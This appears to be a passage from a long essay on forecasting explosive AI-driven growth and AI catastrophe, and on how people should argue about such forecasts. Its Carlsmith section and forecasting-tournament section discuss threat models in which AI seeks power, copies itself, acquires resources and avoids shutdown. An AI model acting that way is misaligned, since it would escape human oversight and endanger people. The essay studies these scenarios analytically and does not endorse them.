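| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Doublings in the mode |
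|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is as large as one of the last two, output will double every one to two weeks. Hanson called such results fantastic, but noted that a similar forecast made before an earlier jump would have seemed just as fantastic. In a later version, Hanson gives the new doubling time in days, and the abstract presents the pattern as only weak evidence.

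The 6.3-year doubling time for industry deserves little trust. It implies growth of about 12% a year. In the model, the world gradually approaches that rate, but actual growth has stayed near 3%, which doubles output every 23 years. Using 23 years instead gives a next doubling time of between one and seven months, which is still far faster than explosive growth requires.

The chance of another jump by 2100 depends heavily on how one counts. Suppose that jumps arrive at random with a constant average rate. If two occurred in a span of length T, the chance of at least one more in a further span t is

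**1 − e^(−2t/T)**

About 74 years of the century remain. World output will double 3.2 times in that period at 3% growth, or 2.1 times at 2%. The industrial mode has lasted about 10 doublings so far, which brings the total for the three modes to about 26.5.

| Unit | Past record | Amount left before 2100 | Chance of another jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, since the first humans | 2 in 2 million | 74 | 0.007% |
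| Years, since the start of farming | 2 in 10,000 | 74 | 1.5% |
| Doublings of output, 2% growth | 2 in 26.5 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Doublings of output, 3% growth | 2 in 26.5 | 3.2 | 21% |

Changing the unit from years to doublings raises the prior at least tenfold without any new evidence. Getting from a prior of 1.5% to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 66, but starting from 21% takes a ratio of less than 4. So two people who disagree about explosive growth may be disagreeing about how to calculate the prior, even if neither has written the calculation down.

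Doublings of the economy fit the timing of past growth modes better than years do. Hunting lasted about 300 times as long as farming, but the economy doubled nearly the same number of times in each. Economic size could plausibly matter because, as Hanson suggests, a new mode may require an economy of a certain size, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. But most past output came after 1800 and brought no new mode, which counts against assuming that the chances rise in strict proportion to output. That assumption would make another jump by 2100 almost certain, since at 3% growth the world would produce several times as much by then as in all of history so far.

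The match between the first two modes could also be a coincidence. The number of doublings under hunting depends on guesses about how many people lived in the Stone Age. And if a mode lasted about eight doublings, the next one should have arrived already. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, he got end dates of 1976 and 1996.

Two events also give only a very rough estimate of a rate. Even if doublings are the right unit, a standard 95% interval for the chance of a jump by 2100 runs from about 3% to 58%. Ege Erdil allowed for this uncertainty in Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a forecasting contest, and put the chance of a new mode within two doublings at 14%. He calculated that raising this to 50% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, and judged that AI had not yet provided evidence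 nearly that strong.

Counting past jumps in growth assumes that growth jumped, but critics in an online discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* argued that it had accelerated smoothly. One cited estimates that British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then by 2% until the early 1900s. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in 116 years, while other farming societies took more than a thousand, so Britain seems to have spent three centuries between the farming and industrial modes of growth. Erdil conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought. But smooth acceleration doesn't easily explain why growth has been slower since 1960. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* after long study of premodern growth, has suggested that growth rose in a single slow step around the industrial revolution.

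### Why growth might speed up again

A reference class this small is weak evidence, so the causes of growth matter more. Davidson's explanation is that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools can produce twice as much with the ideas they already have, and because they also think of new ideas, output more than doubles. Before about 1880, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

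Places that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago provide some evidence for this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by initial population. Two rankings of five places would match by chance once in 120 times. But the larger places also had other advantages, such as Eurasia's supply of plants and animals suitable for farming. Erdil raised a different difficulty, that the industrial revolution began in Britain and not in the much more populous China or India.

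If AI could do any job, investment could produce workers as well as machines, and the old feedback would return. Erdil and Besiroglu show when this makes growth accelerate. Suppose that doubling the inputs other than ideas multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r. When everything that investment can buy doubles, output is multiplied by

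**2^(β + r)**

If doubling the inputs that investment can buy more than doubles output, each round of investment pays for a larger one and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r, so doubling research effort raises technology by only about 25%. Today investment can buy machines but not people, so β is about 0.3, and doubling machines and research together multiplies output by only 1.5. With AI workers, β would be about 1, and doubling research, machines and AI workers together would multiply output by 2.5.

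Growth could become explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match the brain's computation cost about $15,000 at the time. If software used that computation as efficiently as the brain does, and an AI worker were as productive as an average American, an economy that invested about 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. These are large assumptions, and the calculation leaves out regulation and shortages of land or energy, which Erdil and Besiroglu discuss separately.

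### Why the estimates differ

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagreed about how likely explosive growth would be once AI could do most human work. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade, which is a lower annual rate than a single year of 30% growth but has to last longer.

| Forecaster | Capable AI this century | Explosive growth, given such AI | Explosive growth this century |
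|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | More than 30% | More than a third | More than 10%; his best guess is about 30% |
| Besiroglu | About 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Clancy | No estimate | 10–20% | 8–16%, using Besiroglu's 80% |

Multiplying Besiroglu's two figures gives about the even odds that he and Erdil gave in their paper. The paper describes Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson presents it as his overall probability. Erdil had also become more confident since his contest essay. His earlier method gives a chance of about 20% by 2100, so to reach even odds he must have come to assign the case for AI a likelihood ratio of about 4.

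Clancy agreed that past accelerations were a good reason to assign explosive growth some probability. But growth of 20% a year would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and he doubted that economic models remain reliable so far outside the conditions they were built for. He also pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers had each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2%.

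Clancy's main argument was about tasks that machines can't do. Suppose an invention requires many tasks. If machines take over half of them and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and progress is twice as fast. If machines take over 90%, progress is ten times as fast. But inventions also become harder. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while every task needs 1% more work, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. He thought this described the 20th century well.

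Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks slow growth without stopping it. He estimated that once three-quarters of tasks were automated, having ten times as many digital workers would raise output as much as doubling every human input, and that factories could make enough chips to run them. He said Clancy's argument would work only if at least a quarter of tasks resisted automation or if automation took about a century. Clancy answered that dockside cranes and industrial robots could have multiplied in the same way, yet growth had stayed steady.

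By the end of that exchange, they had identified much of what they disagreed about. Both thought that explosive growth would require machines to take over tasks much faster than before, or to take over all of them. The share of work that AI does each year is therefore better evidence than another century of growth statistics. The economists who forecast 3.5% growth even after rapid AI progress seem closer to Clancy's view.

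The philosopher David Thorstad doubts an earlier step, the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the claim needs strong evidence because sustained acceleration is rare, and that several things work against such acceleration. Ideas become harder to find, and doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold up the rest of the process, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power tend to bring much smaller gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that the best-known philosophical arguments for the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, assume the necessary growth without adequately supporting it.

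That criticism has force against anyone who moves from "AI can improve AI" to "AI will improve without limit". It is weaker against the economic argument, because a very large number of ordinary digital workers could produce explosive growth without superhuman intelligence. The value of 0.32 for r already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. But Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and resources apply to both claims, and the formula doesn't account for them.

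### The burden of proof in debate, belief and policy

A juror may think a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty and still vote to acquit, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittal settles what the court will do, but the juror should still think guilt is 80% likely.

In a debate, the burden of proof is a convention that keeps the discussion moving by settling who has to give reasons first and who loses if nobody gives any. When the question is what to believe, every side has a burden, because a person who gives explosive growth a 1% chance has made an estimate, just like a person who gives it 50%. The size of the burden is the likelihood ratio needed to move from the prior to the conclusion. In policy, the burden determines what someone has to show before acting, and it depends on how bad the possible errors would be. For example, a drug company has to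 show that a medicine is safe before selling it, even if most doctors already think it probably is.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* is mostly about what to believe. He put the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, and asked whether such claims face a "massive" burden of proof. One way to get a prior is to ignore everything about AI except how long people have been trying to build it. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing for m more years after n years of failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 65 years of failure by 2021, that gives a 54% chance of success by 2100. A report that Karnofsky cites adapted the rule more cautiously and got 20%. Moving from 20% to two-thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which is a significant but ordinary burden of proof.

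Another of Karnofsky's comparisons produces a much heavier burden of proof. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, and critics had objected that there are a great many centuries. After allowing for how early we may be in the history of civilisation, he arrived at a prior of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180. He thinks other unusual features of the present, such as rapid growth and the recent invention of computers, account for much of that ratio. So he claims only that the burden is smaller than people's first reaction suggests, not that there is none.

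The strongest reply in the comments argued against Karnofsky using his own long-run growth record. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and has doubled about three times since, but growth is now about 3%. Through most of history, three doublings had brought faster growth. The critic took the slowdown as a sign that growth had already peaked. Karnofsky agreed that the point was important and said that without the slowdown he would have written his series very differently. The slowdown is good evidence against simply extending the old curve, but much weaker evidence against Davidson's explanation. Under that explanation, growth should stop accelerating when people have fewer children and accelerate again only if something replaces the missing workers.

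Karnofsky thinks the stakes are too high to ignore every claim that lacks an expert consensus. High stakes are a good reason to investigate a claim, but they don't make it more probable.

Two political scientists, Fisher and Severini (2025), make the opposite mistake in *Making AI Inevitable*. They place a "high argumentative burden" on people who expect AI to transform society. They argue that these people must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the pattern of history stays much the same, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They give good examples of overconfidence, such as the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also trusted their curves too much. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis calculated that internet use would level off at about 72%, and the American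 figure is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini are right that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be sure of every step. But the economic argument needs less than they require. Davidson expects growth at the frontier to slow unless advanced AI arrives, so he doesn't assume that technology will keep growing exponentially. A forecast of steady growth also needs a defense, because most theories that explain steady growth work only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Fisher and Severini add that the burden of proof deserves emphasis because the belief that human-level AI is inevitable drives companies and governments to race for it. This is a reason to be careful with policy and public statements, but it isn't evidence about whether such AI will arrive.

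By 2026 some writers thought the burden of proof had shifted to AI sceptics. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, addresses people who distrust speculation and want clear trends. He points out that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every three months, according to METR, and that customers' spending on AI was rising rapidly. For human-level AI to be very far off, revenue growth would have to slow dramatically, and he thinks those who expect this have to prove it.

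Yarrow Bouchard replied that we can't predict the future from a trend without explaining what causes it, because by that reasoning a car that kept accelerating would eventually exceed the speed of light. Bouchard also said that revenue could grow quickly because AI is useful for a limited range of work, or because of an investment bubble. A supporter of Schubert's conclusion cited the usual pattern for fast-growing software companies, whose growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose the AI companies' combined revenue starts at $30 billion and triples in the first year.

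| What happens to the growth rate | Revenue after five years |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | $7.3 trillion |
| It falls by a third with each doubling | $660 billion |
| It falls by half with each doubling | $330 billion |

Schubert's demand is a fair rule for debate, since a sceptic who predicts a slowdown should be able to say what will cause it. But it doesn't show that continued growth is more likely. Companies that grow this fast nearly always slow down, so the sceptic already has a prior in favour of a slowdown. The same supporter noted that Anthropic had broken the pattern by tripling its revenue in one quarter of 2026, which is a reason to adjust that prior but not to discard it.

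Meyer (2026) makes a similar argument about whether AI understands anything in *Yes AI is intelligent prove me wrong*. He argues that if AI tools give every sign of being intelligent, people who deny that the tools understand anything have to prove it. A sceptic could equally demand that Meyer prove that they do. Settling who has to argue first would not teach either side anything about the tools.

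Policymakers can often decide what to do without settling who is right about explosive growth. Suppose that explosive growth would cause a large loss if nobody had prepared for it, for example through sudden mass unemployment, and that some measure would prevent a tenth of that loss. With Clancy's low figure of 8%, the measure is worth taking if it costs less than 0.8% of the loss. With Besiroglu's 52%, it is worth taking at up to 5.2%. Both should therefore agree on whether to take the measure unless its cost falls between 0.8% and 5.2% of the loss.

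## How to conduct a dispute about extreme change

If a measure costs more than one person would accept but less than another would, they have to argue about the probability itself. Calling explosive growth "absurd" or "inevitable" ends that argument because it leaves an opponent with no premise to dispute or event to watch for. People who disagree about AI have tried several ways to argue more productively, but each can go wrong.

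### Splitting a claim into premises

When an argument is split into separate premises, an opponent can say which one is doubtful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split the case for fearing that AI systems will take power from humanity into six premises. He estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

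| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
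| Some AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of civilisation's future | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The estimate was never precise, since his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% partly with his mood.

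The table is more useful for deciding what to discuss. If Carlsmith became certain of the third premise, his total would rise from 5.1% to about 13%, but if he became certain of the last, it would rise only to 5.4%. Researchers can also look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that can be studied this way, such as that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.

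Multiplying the premises' probabilities also keeps people from overrating a conclusion that needs every premise to be true. Six premises at 80% each multiply to only 26%, and each would need to be about 89% likely for the conclusion to have an even chance.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, because this method can make almost anything look improbable. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

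Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't update enough on the success of earlier stages. Suppose a plan has six stages, and conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each stage succeeds 95% of the time in favourable conditions and 50% of the time in unfavourable ones. Each stage considered alone has a 72.5% chance of success, and multiplying six of these gives 15%. But the true chance of passing all six is 38%, because a plan that passes the early stages is probably in favourable conditions. After five successes, the sixth stage has a 93% chance, which would sound overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the first five succeed.

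People also leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities to individual stages. A sceptic can therefore push the estimated probability of any scenario towards zero by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's most scornful example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A reader pointed out that it is hard to make such assumptions properly. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reason would probably be something surprising, such as cryonics becoming a large industry, which would also improve the chances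 of most later stages.

Kaufman also asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The request was fair, because Silver's forecast is famous for failing, while people rarely write about the long shots that lost as expected.

Carlsmith accepts that his premises could mislead in all these ways. He calls his total a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for that. But he argues that using few premises, or guessing directly at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he had already grown used to his original figures.

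The opposite mistake is to list many routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates then accumulate. If ten independent routes to an upheaval each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one leads to it is 18%. Someone who gives each route 10%, which also sounds modest, gets 65%.

A forecaster can reduce both errors by describing how the early premises came true before estimating the later ones, and by giving a separate probability to all other routes to the conclusion. If the result still differs greatly from a direct estimate of the conclusion, at least one of the two estimates needs to change.

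### Looking for cruxes

Even a good list of premises may not contain a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough search for cruxes about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had changed few minds, so in April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group more time and help.

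Twenty-two participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they argued online and met in pairs every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

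The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to this slight convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the response of governments and the public to AI as the reason.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that could happen by 2030. For the most promising, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers calculated the probability each participant would give to catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives medians for a few questions.

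| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
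| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | Worried | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year from 2023 | Worried | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question about evaluators was expected to narrow the disagreement the most, but only slightly. For the pair of opponents that Rosenberg and colleagues used as typical, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

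Each group would learn a lot if its own experts changed their minds. This is reasonable if those experts would do so only because of new evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is the more likely explanation. But if the experts are also waiting for one another, they are like the students in the smoke-filled room.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he had no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. The groups disagreed more about timing than about the eventual outcome. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their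 forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while worried participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, so laying out six premises might not persuade them.

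The results cover one crux at a time and come from only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Several surprises together might close more of the gap. Still, people who argue about AI for an evening should not expect to agree by the end. Even scholars who design experiments with their opponents often disagree afterward. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that one or both sides had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

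The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same priors can't knowingly disagree if each also knows the others are rational. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Two people who understand each other's arguments and still disagree should therefore compare their priors and the past cases those priors are based on.

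People in a dispute should also check what kind of question divides them. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A test result can help with a factual premise, but it won't settle what "intelligence" means or how much future generations matter.

### Committing in advance

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens. As in the correction for flawed arguments, the overall probability of an upheaval must equal the average of its probabilities with and without the other event, weighted by how likely each case is. So if an event would make someone more worried, its absence must make them less worried, even if only slightly. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls someone who said he would accept evidence as a reason for concern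 but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, a policy that no set of probabilities can satisfy.

Writing forecasts down early makes it harder to reinterpret events afterwards. One question in the 2023 project was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The sceptics said such a result would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's median estimate would fall slightly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. A participant who cites this proof as a reason for much greater alarm, or much greater calm, would have to explain why the earlier forecast was wrong.

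Governments can make similar commitments. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing indicators that would trigger a review of existing plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or carrying out more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to estimate how the future would differ under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

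Indicators fail when people interpret them differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project found the question about AI avoiding shutdown ambiguous. Avoiding shutdown might require only that other copies of a system start up when one stops, or it might require the system to break into secure computing centres, a task that would take a team of human engineers. Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who fears AI might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something that only technically meets the wording.

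An event can also be a sign of danger without causing any. A forecaster may become more worried when a government regulates AI, because the law suggests that something alarming has happened, but still think the law reduces the risk. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so a list of indicators that relies on them needs regular updating.

### Expecting to be alarmed later

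People often say that they will worry about AI when they see something frightening. In the same essay, Carlsmith argues that anyone who expects this to happen should be partly worried already. He imagines someone in 2023 who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. The estimate in 2023 should therefore be

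**0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%**

If the person instead says 10%, because a future model feels unreal, the numbers are inconsistent.

Carlsmith found the same fault in his own report. He had given a 65% chance that the necessary AI would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied that once such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. When he imagined facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

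The argument concerns the average of a person's possible future estimates, not the most likely direction of change. In Carlsmith's example, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. But seeing the sign would lower it to zero, so the average is still 8%.

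This limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Suppose someone's estimate is p, and they give a chance a that it will later be at least x times as high. That possibility alone contributes a × x × p to the average, which can't exceed p, so

**a ≤ 1/x**

A sceptic who puts the probability of disaster at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. This helps explain why the 2023 project found no crux that the sceptics expected to move them far. The same limit applies to people who feel sure of disaster, so someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

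Forecasts of prosperity can be checked for consistency too. Suppose an economist gives explosive growth a 10% chance, but would raise this to 40% if AI companies' revenue passed some threshold by 2030, and gives that a 50% chance. The last two estimates imply at least a 20% chance of explosive growth (0.5 × 40%), so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

The rule works only if the later judgement deserves trust. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will feel likely on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more because that self will have more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* adds the complication that many vague dangers look less serious once people learn more about them. A forecaster can consistently expect most such dangers to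 look less serious later, as long as a few might turn out to be much worse than they look now.

### Rationing strange claims or stating them plainly

Someone who believes a strange forecast also has to decide how to present it. *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014) warns that people who hear a friend argue for veganism, open borders and freezing the dead may dismiss all three. It suggests choosing one unusual cause, dressing conventionally, and proposing milder policies when these would do almost as much good. The essayist Gwern speaks of an "idiosyncrasy budget", and cites Robin Hanson's advice to conform in most things and deviate in a few.

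The post says its evidence is not strong, but there is some support from social psychology. In an experiment Edwin Hollander published in 1960, groups were influenced more by a competent member who conformed at first and broke their rules later than by one who broke them at the start.

Critics answered that the budget isn't fixed, since an unusual opinion can attract people who are open to radical ideas. They also warned that someone who keeps adjusting a message to sound normal may lose track of what is true. The post's author had written it for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. By 2022 the author was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm, and thought the movement's strangeness helped draw attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk.

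*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction, recommends saying plainly what one believes. It argues that listeners pick up social cues, so they take a danger less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed to mention it. Its evidence is mainly one campaigner's experience. A 1969 experiment by the psychologist Serge Moscovici and colleagues gives limited support, because it found that a minority was more persuasive when it was consistent, even though it was wrong. Two actors in a group of six called blue slides green. When they did so every time, the other members gave the same wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% when the actors were inconsistent.

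The two kinds of advice are compatible if a speaker limits the number of strange claims but states each one plainly. The speaker still has to give every audience the same probability. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe misleads people whether they call it remote or say that AI will kill everyone.

Experiments don't show that vivid scenarios change minds better than abstract arguments. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research in 1982 and found that vivid information usually had little or no extra effect on judgements. A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. So a scenario may be better at getting people to prepare for a danger they already accept than at convincing them that it is likely. It can also make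 them overestimate how likely the danger is, because of the conjunction fallacy.

Facts chosen for a particular listener may work better than either. In earlier experiments, a chatbot that answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory reduced that belief substantially and durably. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this also works when people think they are talking to a human. But known facts can refute a conspiracy theory, whereas much of the evidence about a forecast for 2100 does not exist yet. The participants in the 2023 project heard replies to their own arguments for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

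### Standards for both sides

A forecast needs a probability and a date before anyone can test it. Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast disagree about whether world output will grow by 30% in at least one year before 2060. They agree to watch for a manufacturing industry in which machines do nearly all the work and output grows by 30% a year for three years running. The forecasts below are invented, but those in each column are consistent with each other.

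| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth before 2060 | 3% | 80% |
| Such an industry by 2035 | 10% | 70% |
| Explosive growth, if the industry appears | 15% | 93% |
| Explosive growth, if it does not | 1.7% | 50% |
| Logarithmic score in 2035, if it appears | −2.30 | −0.36 |
| Logarithmic score in 2035, if it does not | −0.11 | −1.20 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic have now each named a result that would count against them, and they will have some evidence in 2035 instead of waiting until 2060. If the industry appears, an onlooker should multiply by 7 the odds that the enthusiast understands the subject better. If it doesn't, the onlooker should divide those odds by 3. Someone who finds a single number too precise can give a range, but a range of 0% to 100% doesn't answer the question.

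Each side also has to answer its strongest opponent. A sceptic who refutes Ray Kurzweil's dates still has to answer Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation about cheap digital workers, and an enthusiast who mocks people for saying that machines can't think still has to answer Clancy's argument about the tasks that machines leave undone. A good test, which the 2023 project used, is to summarise the opposing case to someone who holds it and ask whether the summary is right.

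Asking whether bias explains the disagreement is useful only after this. Yudkowsky wrote that motivated sceptics are tempted to add stages to an argument. Kaufman took this as a comment on himself and answered that he would love cryonics to work, because he would otherwise lose many people he cared about. Nobody could tell from his motives whether any of his probabilities was wrong.

Bias matters when a listener has to rely on someone's judgement. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. A sceptic whose colleagues all find the subject silly has the same problem. Listeners should give less weight to both people's overall estimates, but they still have to judge each premise on its evidence.
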